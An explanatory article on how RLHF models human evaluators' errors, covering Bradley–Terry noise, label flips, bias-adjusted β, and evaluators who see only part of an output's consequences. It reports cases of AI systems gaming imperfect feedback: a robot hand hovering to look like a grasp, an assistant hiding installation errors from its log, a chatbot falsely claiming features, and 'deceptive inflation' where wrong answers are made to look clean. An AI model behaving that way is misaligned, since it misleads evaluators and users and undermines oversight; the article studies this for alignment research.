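# Modelling imperfect human feedback when evaluators cannot see the full consequences of an AI's output

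## How human judgements become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human evaluators' judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour, such as a backflip or a helpful answer, but cannot write a formula for it. Evaluators often see only part of what an output does, so they sometimes approve outputs they would reject if they knew more, and training then rewards those outputs.

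OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early example in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object and evaluators judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved because they could not judge depth from a flat picture. Hovering in the right line of sight is presumably also easier to learn than grasping. The researchers fixed this fault by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. They could do that because they knew what information the video lacked. With a long research report or a log of several thousand lines, finding out what the evaluator missed may take as much work as the task itself.

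### From a judgement to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, set out the underlying procedure in the same year. The procedure trains a policy, the rule by which an AI system chooses its outputs or actions. The policy acts at random at first. From time to time, the software shows an evaluator two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The evaluator marks one as better, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. The software leaves out pairs that can't be compared. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these judgements to score behaviour. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to earn higher scores, and the cycle repeats with clips from the changed policy.

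The reward model saves labour, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically watch. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, an evaluator made about 900 comparisons between clips in less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. The reward model supplied every reward in that training, nearly all of them for behaviour that no person had seen. A mistake in the evaluator's judgements can therefore affect the rewards for much more behaviour than the clips show.

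*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account for language models. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the team trained a reward model to predict the preferred answer in each pair. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

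Evaluators can also rate outputs one at a time or mark them correct or incorrect, and developers can fit a reward model to those judgements. The InstructGPT contractors rated outputs from 1 to 7, but the team used those ratings to assess finished models.

Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy's answers drifted away from those of the imitation-trained model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the usual reason in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians: the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may exploit its weaknesses without getting any better at the task. The penalty limits this exploitation but does not correct the reward model's scores.

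Two algorithms dominate this last stage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples fresh outputs from the current policy, makes the better-scoring ones more probable, and clips each update so that moving the policy far in one step brings no benefit. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO keeps the same assumption about how evaluators choose, so mistaken preferences affect the policy under either algorithm.

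### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how a choice depends on value. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952; in work on AI it often goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. In the form that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give it, the probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B is

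P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B)))

A and B are two outputs or, for a system that acts in several steps, two complete courses of events. G is the true return, which is the value, by the evaluator's own standards, of everything an output leads to, including what the evaluator cannot see. In a task with many steps, G is the sum of the rewards from each step, often with later rewards counting for less. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at x = 0 and approaches 1 for large positive x and 0 for large negative x.

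The remaining symbol, β, is the rationality parameter, a positive number for how consistently the evaluator chooses the better option. Near zero, choices are coin tosses. As β grows, the evaluator picks the higher return almost every time. Liu and colleagues describe studies that give each evaluator a separate β as a measure of reliability, and they add that one number per person may be too coarse, since someone can be dependable on one sort of prompt and careless on another. (Papers on DPO also write β for the weight of the drift penalty, which is a different quantity.)

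We first assume that the evaluator in the robot hand example can see the scene from every side. A firm grasp has a return of 2 and a plain miss a return of 0. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the grasp with probability σ(2), about 0.88, and so gets about 12 in 100 comparisons wrong. That probability falls to σ(1), about 0.73, for a more careless evaluator with β = 0.5, and rises to σ(6), about 0.998, for one with β = 3. Most errors come from near-ties. If the two returns differed by only 0.2, the evaluator with β = 1 would choose correctly about 55% of the time.

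Real evaluators are noisy enough for this to matter. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If two people independently pick the better answer with probability p, they agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time, so 72.6% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.84. In the formula, β(G(A) − G(B)) is then about 1.6 for a typical pair. This estimate is rough because it treats all pairs as equally hard and assumes that the contractors' mistakes were independent.

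Training fits the reward model by looking for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(score of the preferred output − score of the other). If the model gives the preferred output 1.5 and the other 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31 and training adjusts the model more. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features.

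### Recovering the true return

If the evaluator sees everything and makes enough comparisons, the procedure finds the correct differences in return. The logistic function is one-to-one, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. Suppose the grasp beats the miss in 88% of a very large number of comparisons. The logarithm of the odds, log(0.88/0.12), is about 2, which is the difference in return when β = 1. Suppose also that the miss beats a third outcome, in which the hand knocks the object off the table, 73% of the time. The return of the knock is then about 1 below that of the miss. The model predicts that the grasp will beat the knock in σ(3), or about 95%, of comparisons, which can be tested by comparing the two directly.

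In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the general result for a system that acts over many steps. The probabilities of preferring one complete run to another determine the return of every possible run, up to a constant shared by all runs. They do not fully determine the rewards of single steps, because one can shift reward between steps while changing every run's return by the same amount.

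The constant can't be recovered from the choices because the formula contains only differences between returns, so adding 10 to both leaves every choice probability unchanged. The constant also doesn't affect which policy is best, because policies are compared by their average return, and adding 10 to every outcome raises every policy's average by 10. For example, a hand that grasps the object in 60% of attempts and otherwise misses averages 1.2, while one that succeeds in 30% averages 0.6. After the addition they average 11.2 and 10.6, so the first still leads by 0.6.

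For language models, Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt, because evaluators compare only answers to the same prompt and the policy does not control which prompt it receives. Developers set the constant by convention. For instance, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

Recovering rewards from choices depends on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator who never erred would always prefer the grasp to the miss, whether it was better by 2 or by 200, so the choices would reveal the order of the outcomes but not how much better one was than another. Skalse and colleagues note that the order is not enough when outcomes involve chance. For example, if a grasp is worth 2 and a miss 0, a hand that always misses averages 0. A second hand grasps the object half the time and knocks it down the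 other half. If a knock is worth −1, the second hand averages 0.5 and is better than the first. If a knock is worth −5, it averages −1.5 and is worse, although the order of the three outcomes is the same.

The errors must therefore have exactly the shape the formula gives them, an assumption that is harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues already doubted it in 2017. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed that 10% of responses were random. Under that assumption, people choose the option with the higher return in only 95% of comparisons, even when the difference in return is enormous. Applying the plain formula with β = 1 to that 95% would give a difference of about 2.9, when the true difference might be 10 or 100.

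The model also needs a value for β. If β is unknown, the choices determine only β times the return. This scaling preserves the order of policies but changes how heavily the reward counts against the drift penalty. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are rarely Boltzmann-rational and that their proofs assume unlimited data. Lang and colleagues call the assumption of Boltzmann rationality false in practice but keep it as an optimistic one, expecting real evaluators to cause problems at least as serious.

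### False positives and false negatives

When outputs are either right or wrong, an incorrect output that the evaluator approves is a false positive, and a correct output that the evaluator rejects is a false negative. Counting these errors requires a more reliable verdict than the evaluator's own. For example, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long reading passage, then checked their judgements against answers that several people had settled on with no time limit.

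Wen and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of incorrect outputs that evaluators approve. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and approves 54 of the correct answers and 16 of the incorrect ones. The evaluator has approved 70 answers, though only 60 were correct. The false positive rate is 16 out of 40, or 40%, and the false negative rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The choice of denominator matters because the overall error rate, 22%, hides the difference between these two rates.

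A false positive rewards the policy for incorrect behaviour and makes it more likely to repeat that behaviour, while a false negative makes correct behaviour rarer. Evaluators do not approve outputs outright in pairwise comparisons, but ranking an incorrect output equal to or above a correct one is equivalent to approving it.

The hovering hand was a false positive of this sort, and fitting the Bradley–Terry formula does not reveal it. Hovering is worth 0, the same as a miss, but through the single camera it looks like a grasp. Evaluators who see only that view therefore split evenly between hovering and grasping, and prefer hovering to a plain miss 88% of the time. Those percentages fit the formula perfectly, with returns of 2 for the grasp, 2 for hovering and 0 for the miss. Further comparisons from the same camera would only confirm these returns.

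Evaluators of language models can face the same difficulty even when they see the entire output. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. The contractors could not see the part of an answer's return that depended on how people used it.

Lang and colleagues note that earlier theory of RLHF assumed full observation. The formula uses G, the value of what actually happened, but an evaluator can respond only to what an output appears to have done. If the evaluator sees everything that matters, the apparent and actual values are the same, and the comparisons recover the true return.

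## Separating random mistakes from systematic error

The Bradley–Terry formula treats evaluators' mistakes as random, and under that assumption more comparisons bring the reward model closer to the true return. A systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of output, so the reward model learns it, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it. Researchers' error models range from a single reliability parameter for all evaluators to a consistent bias on certain outputs.

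### One β for everyone, or one for each evaluator

With a single β, an evaluator's reliability depends only on the difference in return between two outputs, regardless of who is judging or what the outputs are about. This is a fair approximation when evaluators have the same training and judge similar material under similar conditions.

When a team mixes experts with novices, or careful people with hurried ones, a separate rationality parameter β for each evaluator describes it better than a single shared β. Suppose that half the evaluators have β = 3 and half have β = 0.5. The team prefers the better output in 86% of comparisons when the returns differ by 2, and in 94% when they differ by 4. A single-β model with β = 1 still ranks the outputs correctly, but it gives differences of 1.85 and 2.76, so the second difference looks one and a half times as large as the first when it is really twice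 as large.

As Liu and colleagues describe, some researchers also let β depend on the type of prompt or the evaluator's background, and others use the estimated values to decide whom to ask next. These estimates all measure how well an evaluator's choices fit the rewards inferred from the whole group, so if most of the group shares a bias, an evaluator who resists it will look unreliable.

### Random label flips

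An evaluator can also form the right judgement and press the wrong button. The usual model assumes that each recorded preference flips with the same probability ε, whatever the outputs are. Let p be the probability that the evaluator prefers A. The record shows A if the evaluator prefers A and no flip occurs, or if the evaluator prefers B and a flip does occur:

recorded preference for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

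If evaluators prefer an output with probability p = 0.9 and each recorded choice is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, that output wins 0.74 of the recorded comparisons on average. The margin above one half shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24, because flips multiply every margin by 1 − 2ε. That factor is positive as long as ε is below one half, so the output evaluators prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. More data makes up for the smaller margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the majority of 50 such comparisons favours the wrong output less than 0.4% of the time. Anyone who knows ε can also recover p, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. The 10% of random responses that Christiano and colleagues assumed correspond to ε = 0.05, because a random response matches the evaluator's preference half the time.

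Flips do more damage if developers ignore them and fit the plain formula. As with those random responses, large differences in return then shrink the most. With ε = 0.2, no difference can look larger than log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. In the robot hand example, suppose β = 1, a grasp is worth 2, a miss 0 and a knock −5. A hand that grasps the object in 70% of attempts and knocks it down in the other 30% averages −0.1, slightly worse than always missing. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, comparisons against the miss would value the grasp at about 1.0 and the knock at about −1.4. The same hand would then appear to average about 0.3, better than always missing. Although flips preserve the order of outcomes, leaving ε out of the model can change the order of policies.

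### A β for each comparison

Some comparisons are harder than the difference in return suggests. Two long proofs may differ greatly in value and still be hard to tell apart, especially under time pressure. A model can represent this by giving each comparison its own β. The choices alone cannot determine each β, because a single choice cannot show whether the two outputs were close in value or the evaluator was unreliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that estimated difficulty from other data, such as clicks, time spent, or a model's predictions.

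Lowering β can at most make the evaluators in this model choose at random, so the model cannot represent evaluators who usually prefer the worse output.

### A consistent bias on some kinds of output

People sometimes prefer the worse answer consistently. Horter and colleagues illustrate this with a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

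Suppose that 80% of evaluators make this mistake. The estimate of that share has a standard error of 4 percentage points after 100 comparisons and 0.4 points after 10,000. The extra data only makes the estimate more precise, and the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher. Asking more people does not help, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person and leaves the ones they share. Missing information can cause shared errors, as it did with the hovering hand.

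The flip formula covers this case if ε is above one half on the affected outputs. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.8, the recorded preference is 0.26, whereas ε = 0.2 would give 0.74. Such a reversal is easy to overlook in aggregate figures. If it affects 5% of comparisons and the flip rate on the rest is 20%, the overall flip rate is 23%, which looks like slightly more random noise. The share may not stay at 5% during training. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model can be accurate on average over the recorded comparisons while training moves the policy towards outputs the reward model misjudges.

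### Finding out where the bias lies

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tried to calculate how much harm a bias on a fraction of prompts does. The paper supposes that prompts arrive at random and that evaluators are biased on a share α of them. Two hypotheses about the true reward, "plus" and "minus", disagree only on those prompts. Under plus, a label on one of these prompts favours the truly better answer with probability ½ + δ (Gaikwad writes ε for δ), and under minus with probability ½ − δ. Labels on all other prompts are coin flips. This assumption is odd, since real feedback is presumably most useful where it is unbiased, but it makes the biased prompts the only possible source of information. The average value lost by adopting the policy that suits the wrong hypothesis is γ.

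In the version of 15 September 2025, the main theorem states that any learning algorithm with n queries will, under the less favourable hypothesis, lose on average at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4δ · atanh(2δ)

Here κ measures how much information one label from a biased prompt gives about which hypothesis is true. For small δ it is about 8δ². If evaluators are biased on 1% of prompts and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed loss is about 0.20γ after 1,000 queries, 0.03γ after 10,000 and practically nothing after 50,000. In the abstract on the paper's listing page, Gaikwad claims that learning needs "exponentially many samples", but the theorem does not show this. The number of queries it requires grows in proportion to 1/(αδ²), so learning from a rare, weak signal takes many queries, but not exponentially many.

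In the second result, an oracle reveals which prompts are affected, and the algorithm asks for judgements only on those and takes a majority vote. In the same example, about 920 judgements bring the expected loss down to 1% of γ. The algorithm must look through about 92,000 prompts to find enough affected ones. Gaikwad counts all of these as queries, so the formula again contains 1/(αδ²). The oracle reduces the human work, since without it the lower bound requires at least 16,000 queries for the same loss. An imperfect detector also helps, but if it catches only half the affected prompts, the algorithm has to search through twice as many prompts.

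The argument has a gap, however. Suppose answer A is better under plus and answer B is better under minus. Under plus, evaluators choose A with probability ½ + δ. Under minus, they choose the better answer, B, with probability ½ − δ, so they again choose A with probability ½ + δ. The labels look the same under both hypotheses, so no amount of data can separate them, even if one knows which prompts are affected. Gaikwad's proofs treat the label frequencies as different. They would differ on comparisons whose correct answer is the same under both hypotheses, because those would show whether evaluators tend to be right or wrong. So one needs to know where the bias lies and have some comparisons with known answers. Gaikwad presents the paper as a working draft and describes a simulation to test the theory, but reports no results from it.

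### Lowering β where bias is likely

Horter and colleagues did run experiments. In their method, a language model acts as a bias detector. It reads the prompt, the two answers and the evaluator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The comparison then receives

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for instance, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The team chose k and θ using validation examples with known answers. D depends on the answer the evaluator chose, not just on the question. Someone who answers the Linda problem correctly therefore keeps nearly full weight, even though the question invites a mistake.

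The main test used CogBias, a set of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. For each case the team paired the least biased answer, which they treated as correct, with the most biased one. They simulated biased evaluators instead of using human judges, labelling the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one. They fitted a reward model to these labels, trained the small open model Mistral-7B against it, and tested the result on 2,900 new prompts with ten answers to each.

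| Training on CogBias | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| 3:1 biased labels, fixed β = 1 | 1.8% |
| 3:1 biased labels, β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as β = 1. A fixed β changes the size of every score difference but not its direction, so the three biased labels always outweigh the one correct label. If β varies and the reward model can score each pair freely, the correct answer gets the higher score when the β on its one label is more than three times the β on each biased label. A higher proportion of biased labels requires a larger ratio. Accuracy with the adjusted β fell to 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by 5:1, and rose to 82.7% when the numbers were equal, compared with 47.9% with β = 1.

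The method also depends on the detector. On held-out pairs it identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely between biases. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate, the trained model gained over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four on which it was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. When the detector's accuracy is near chance, biased and correct labels get similar values of β, so the majority of labels still determines the result. On some biases the detector initially rated the less biased answer as the more biased one. The team used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores.

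Horter and colleagues argue that even a coarse detector is enough. They added noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the adjustment to β still did more good than harm on average. But that test compared only the values of β, and when wrong labels outnumber correct ones 3:1, a slightly higher β on the correct label would not change which answer wins.

The results were partly replicated in other tests. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, rose from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after. On a smaller set of 205 questions, the adjusted β gave 49.2% correct answers, compared with 9–10% for fixed β. However, with only 21 test questions, the 8.3-point gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Training on CogBias with the adjusted β did not significantly change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

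These are strong results for simulated evaluators, but the pairs made detection easier than it would usually be. Each contained one biased answer and one correct one, so a detector that recognised the biased answer had also found the correct one. Two ordinary answers can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, and both may be biased. Horter and colleagues also raise an ethical objection themselves, that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer may be paternalistic. They reply that they overrule preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

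### Why behaviour cannot reveal both biases and values

Without labelled examples, people's biases and values cannot be learned together from their behaviour, however much of it is observed, unless we make further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

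If an evaluator chooses A over B 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula allows two explanations. A may be better by 2.2 with β = 1, or B may be better by 2.2 with β = −1, in which case the evaluator wants B but usually picks A by mistake. Both explanations predict every choice equally well. Developers rule out the second by requiring β to be positive, but no data justifies that requirement.

More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

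- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and wants to do anything else.
- The person wants nothing, and the behaviour is a fixed habit.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a realistic explanation also adds little length, so we cannot use simplicity even to distinguish what people want from the opposite.

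Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They call this claim a conjecture and support it with qualitative evidence, such as disagreements between cultures about what counts as rational.

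Armstrong and Mindermann are still hopeful, because people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree. People must therefore share some beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which the two researchers call normative assumptions. An AI system could start from a few of these and learn the rest from data. For example, developers might assume that evaluators usually prefer the correct answer on short, easy questions. The labelled examples in Horter and colleagues' method serve a similar purpose, because they show which answers count as mistakes.

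Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help reveal what they wanted. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she calls because she has worked out her chances from the cards and expects to win, she wants the money. If she calls because she has read Bob's behaviour and expects to lose, she wants to please him. The call is the same in both cases, so an observer would need to see her reasoning and also know what each step in it stood for.

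### How much a wrong model of the evaluator matters

Any practical model of evaluators will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much its errors affect the inferred rewards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various known irrationalities in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task, then inferred their rewards using either the correct model of the irrationality or the Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, one simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a second one was out of sight. Under the Boltzmann model, this route would imply that the nearby reward was not much worse than the other.

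That mismatch was large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small mismatch is safe. They studied rewards inferred from people's actions, not from comparisons, and measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

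Hong and colleagues' first theorem gives a discouraging result for actions that can vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible human who differs from the model by as little as one likes, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its maximum. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. If the data contains a steering angle of 12.3 degrees, this imaginary driver strongly favours 12.3 and almost never chooses 12.2 or 12.4. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to behave like this.

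Their second theorem excludes such cases. It assumes strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the logarithm of each action's probability is a curve with a single peak as the reward parameters change, with at least a minimum curvature c. Informally, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

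Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the reward error, so improving an imperfect model is still useful. Results from grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, were consistent with this, both for simulated biases and for a bias derived from how real people played.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the parameters can still lead to bad decisions, because some environments magnify small differences between the learned and the true reward. The assumption is also demanding, because it requires every reward parameter to affect behaviour in every situation. It would fail if one parameter mattered only for legal questions, since choices about recipes would provide no information about that parameter. The guarantee therefore does not cover a reward model that has to learn something separate about a rare type of output, and a consistent bias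 there could still leave the model badly wrong.

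## Describing what the evaluator sees and believes

To predict the consistent errors that missing information causes, we need a model of what evaluators see and what they conclude from it.

### Why consequences go missing

Evaluators don't see some of the consequences of an AI's output. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT with web browsing, where users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the pages the chatbot read. In another example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator judges its work from a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show when an installation has failed.

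An evaluator may also see everything relevant but be unable to work out the consequences. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, used chess to illustrate this when Filan interviewed him in *33*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Both players see the whole board, but a program that examines ten times as many continuations as its opponent can calculate the value of positions the opponent never considers. Emmons suggested treating such a value as a variable that only the program can see. He added that their paper contains nothing precise about this case.

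Other consequences have not yet happened when the evaluator gives a judgement. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an exchange in which a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the chatbot claimed that two did. A shopper who believes this may rate the conversation highly and later regret the purchase. A specification sheet would have prevented this mistake, but no document could show whether the television will still work in five years. Liang and colleagues call uncertainty about the present "perceptual" and uncertainty about the future "predictive", and argue that either can misdirect training.

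### From an outcome to a preference

Lang and colleagues' model starts with an outcome, s, the complete course of events that an output leads to. Its true return is G(s). The AI sees the whole outcome, while the evaluator sees only an observation, o. In the robot hand example, a firm grasp (worth 2) and a hover (worth 0) produce the same picture.

The evaluator then forms a belief, B(s | o), the probability it gives to outcome s after seeing observation o. For each observation, these probabilities must add up to 1, but they don't have to be sensible. Suppose an evaluator who sees the hand around the object gives probability 0.9 to a grasp and 0.1 to a hover.

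The perceived return is the average of the true returns, weighted by these probabilities:

Ĝ(o) = sum over all outcomes s of B(s | o) · G(s)

For this picture it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Finally, the evaluator chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with perceived returns in place of true ones:

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = σ(β(Ĝ(o₁) − Ĝ(o₂)))

If the camera clearly shows a plain miss, the perceived return of the miss is 0. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the grasp to the miss with probability σ(1.8), or about 0.86, and prefers the hover to the miss with the same probability. A reward model fitted to many such choices will therefore score both the grasp and the hover 1.8 above the miss, which undervalues the grasp by 0.2 and overvalues the hover by 1.8.

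The absence of a message is also an observation. In Lang and colleagues' software example, the assistant first installs a graphics driver, which gives a return of 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Suppose the log contains only the driver installation. Either the assistant stopped there, for a return of 1, or it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, for a return of −5 in the version the team used for its main experiments. An evaluator who gives the hidden failure a probability of 0.1 perceives a return of 0.4, while one who gives it a probability of 0.5 perceives −2. Both see the same log, and neither perceives a return that matches either possible outcome.

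Missing information distorts the perceived return only when the outcomes that the evaluator confuses differ in value. For example, if the CUDA installation succeeds, the log shows the success whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The evaluator can't tell whether it did, but both outcomes are worth 11, so the perceived return is correct.

The model includes full observation as a special case. If every outcome produces a distinct observation, and the evaluator always gives probability 1 to the outcome that occurred, then Ĝ(o) equals G(s) and the formula becomes the original Bradley–Terry model. Both conditions are needed. The chess player sees a different board for each position, so the observation is complete, but the player's belief is still spread over several possible results.

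Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not calculate averages over complete sequences of events, and at best form beliefs about a few features of those sequences. The model is still useful because it separates what evaluators could see from what they concluded from it.

### Confidence, calibration and β

People often confuse an evaluator's confidence, calibration and rationality. Confidence is how strongly the evaluator's belief favours one outcome. Calibrated evaluators are right as often as they expect to be, so if they give each of many answers a 90% chance of being correct, about 90% of those answers will be. The rationality parameter β measures only how consistently the evaluator picks the option with the higher perceived return, not whether their beliefs are accurate. As Emmons explained to Filan, the belief describes which facts the evaluator takes into account, and β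 describes how noisy the choice is given those facts.

Confidence and β are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect on choices. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and evaluators compare a clean-looking answer with one that contains an obvious mistake. An evaluator who is 90% confident in the clean answer and has β = 2 chooses it with probability σ(1.8), or 86%. An evaluator who is only 60% confident but has β = 3 chooses it just as often, so we can't tell the two evaluators apart from this comparison alone.

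An evaluator with a high β and a wrong belief makes the same error repeatedly. Emmons gave the example of someone who mistakes red for blue and blue for red, perhaps because of a faulty display setting. Suppose red is worth 1 more than blue. With β = 1, this evaluator picks blue 73% of the time, and with β = 5, more than 99% of the time. Being more consistent makes the evaluator's choices worse. A developer who fits the plain formula with a positive β would conclude that blue is better.

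Calibration depends on the policy as well as the evaluator, so an evaluator can become miscalibrated without changing. Suppose that 80% of a policy's answers are correct, and that all of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones look clean. Out of 100 answers, 80 correct ones and 10 incorrect ones look clean, so an answer that looks clean is correct with probability 80/90, or about 0.89. An evaluator who has learned this probability from experience is calibrated.

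Now suppose that training makes every incorrect answer look clean while the share of correct answers stays the same. All 100 answers now look clean, so the probability that a clean answer is correct falls to 0.80. An evaluator who does not notice the change still believes it is 0.89. This evaluator is as confident as before and has the same β, but is no longer calibrated.

| | Before training | After training |
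|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 80% |
| Incorrect answers that look clean | 50% | 100% |
| Real chance that a clean answer is correct | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Chance according to an evaluator who does not notice | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average perceived return | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The average perceived return rises because the evaluator now values all 100 answers at 0.89, whereas before, 10 were visibly wrong and valued at 0. The policy scores better without getting any more answers right, which is a simple case of deceptive inflation.

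An evaluator who noticed the change and lowered the estimate to 0.80 would be calibrated again but would still be unable to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Emmons describes an extreme case in which a robot works in a room without a camera. Because the evaluator can't see the room, they may know exactly how often the robot does a good job and still have no idea whether it did one today.

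### An evaluator who knows the policy

The main model doesn't specify where the evaluator's beliefs come from. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues work out what an ideal reasoner would believe. This reasoner starts with a probability for each policy the AI might be following, and knows how actions change the world and how the world produces observations. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to jointly update its beliefs about what has happened so far and which policy the AI is following. This describes missing observations well, but it doesn't fit the chess player, because an ideal reasoner would work out the value of the position.

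Lang and colleagues prove that if the ideal reasoner also knows exactly which policy the AI is following, the average perceived return equals the average true return. In the example of the clean answers, this evaluator would value each clean answer at 0.89 before training and 0.80 afterwards. Before training, the evaluator overvalues 10 incorrect answers by 0.89 each and undervalues 80 correct ones by 0.11 each. Each error totals about 8.9, so the two cancel. After training, the evaluator overvalues 20 incorrect answers by 0.80 each and undervalues 80 correct ones by 0.20 each, and the two errors again cancel, at 16 each. The average perceived return is 0.80 both before and after training, so making mistakes look clean does not raise it.

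The general proof works the same way. It multiplies how often each observation occurs by the probability that the evaluator gives to an outcome after that observation, then adds up the results. By Bayes' rule, the total is how often the outcome really occurs, so the evaluator's average is correct however little the observations reveal. Even with no observations, an evaluator who knows the policy could calculate what it achieves on average.

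Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and the way developers train AI systems makes them even harder to satisfy, because the policy changes while evaluators are judging its outputs. A reward model fitted to their earlier judgements still gives clean answers the value they had under the earlier policy, so even an ideal evaluator would have to judge new outputs after every change.

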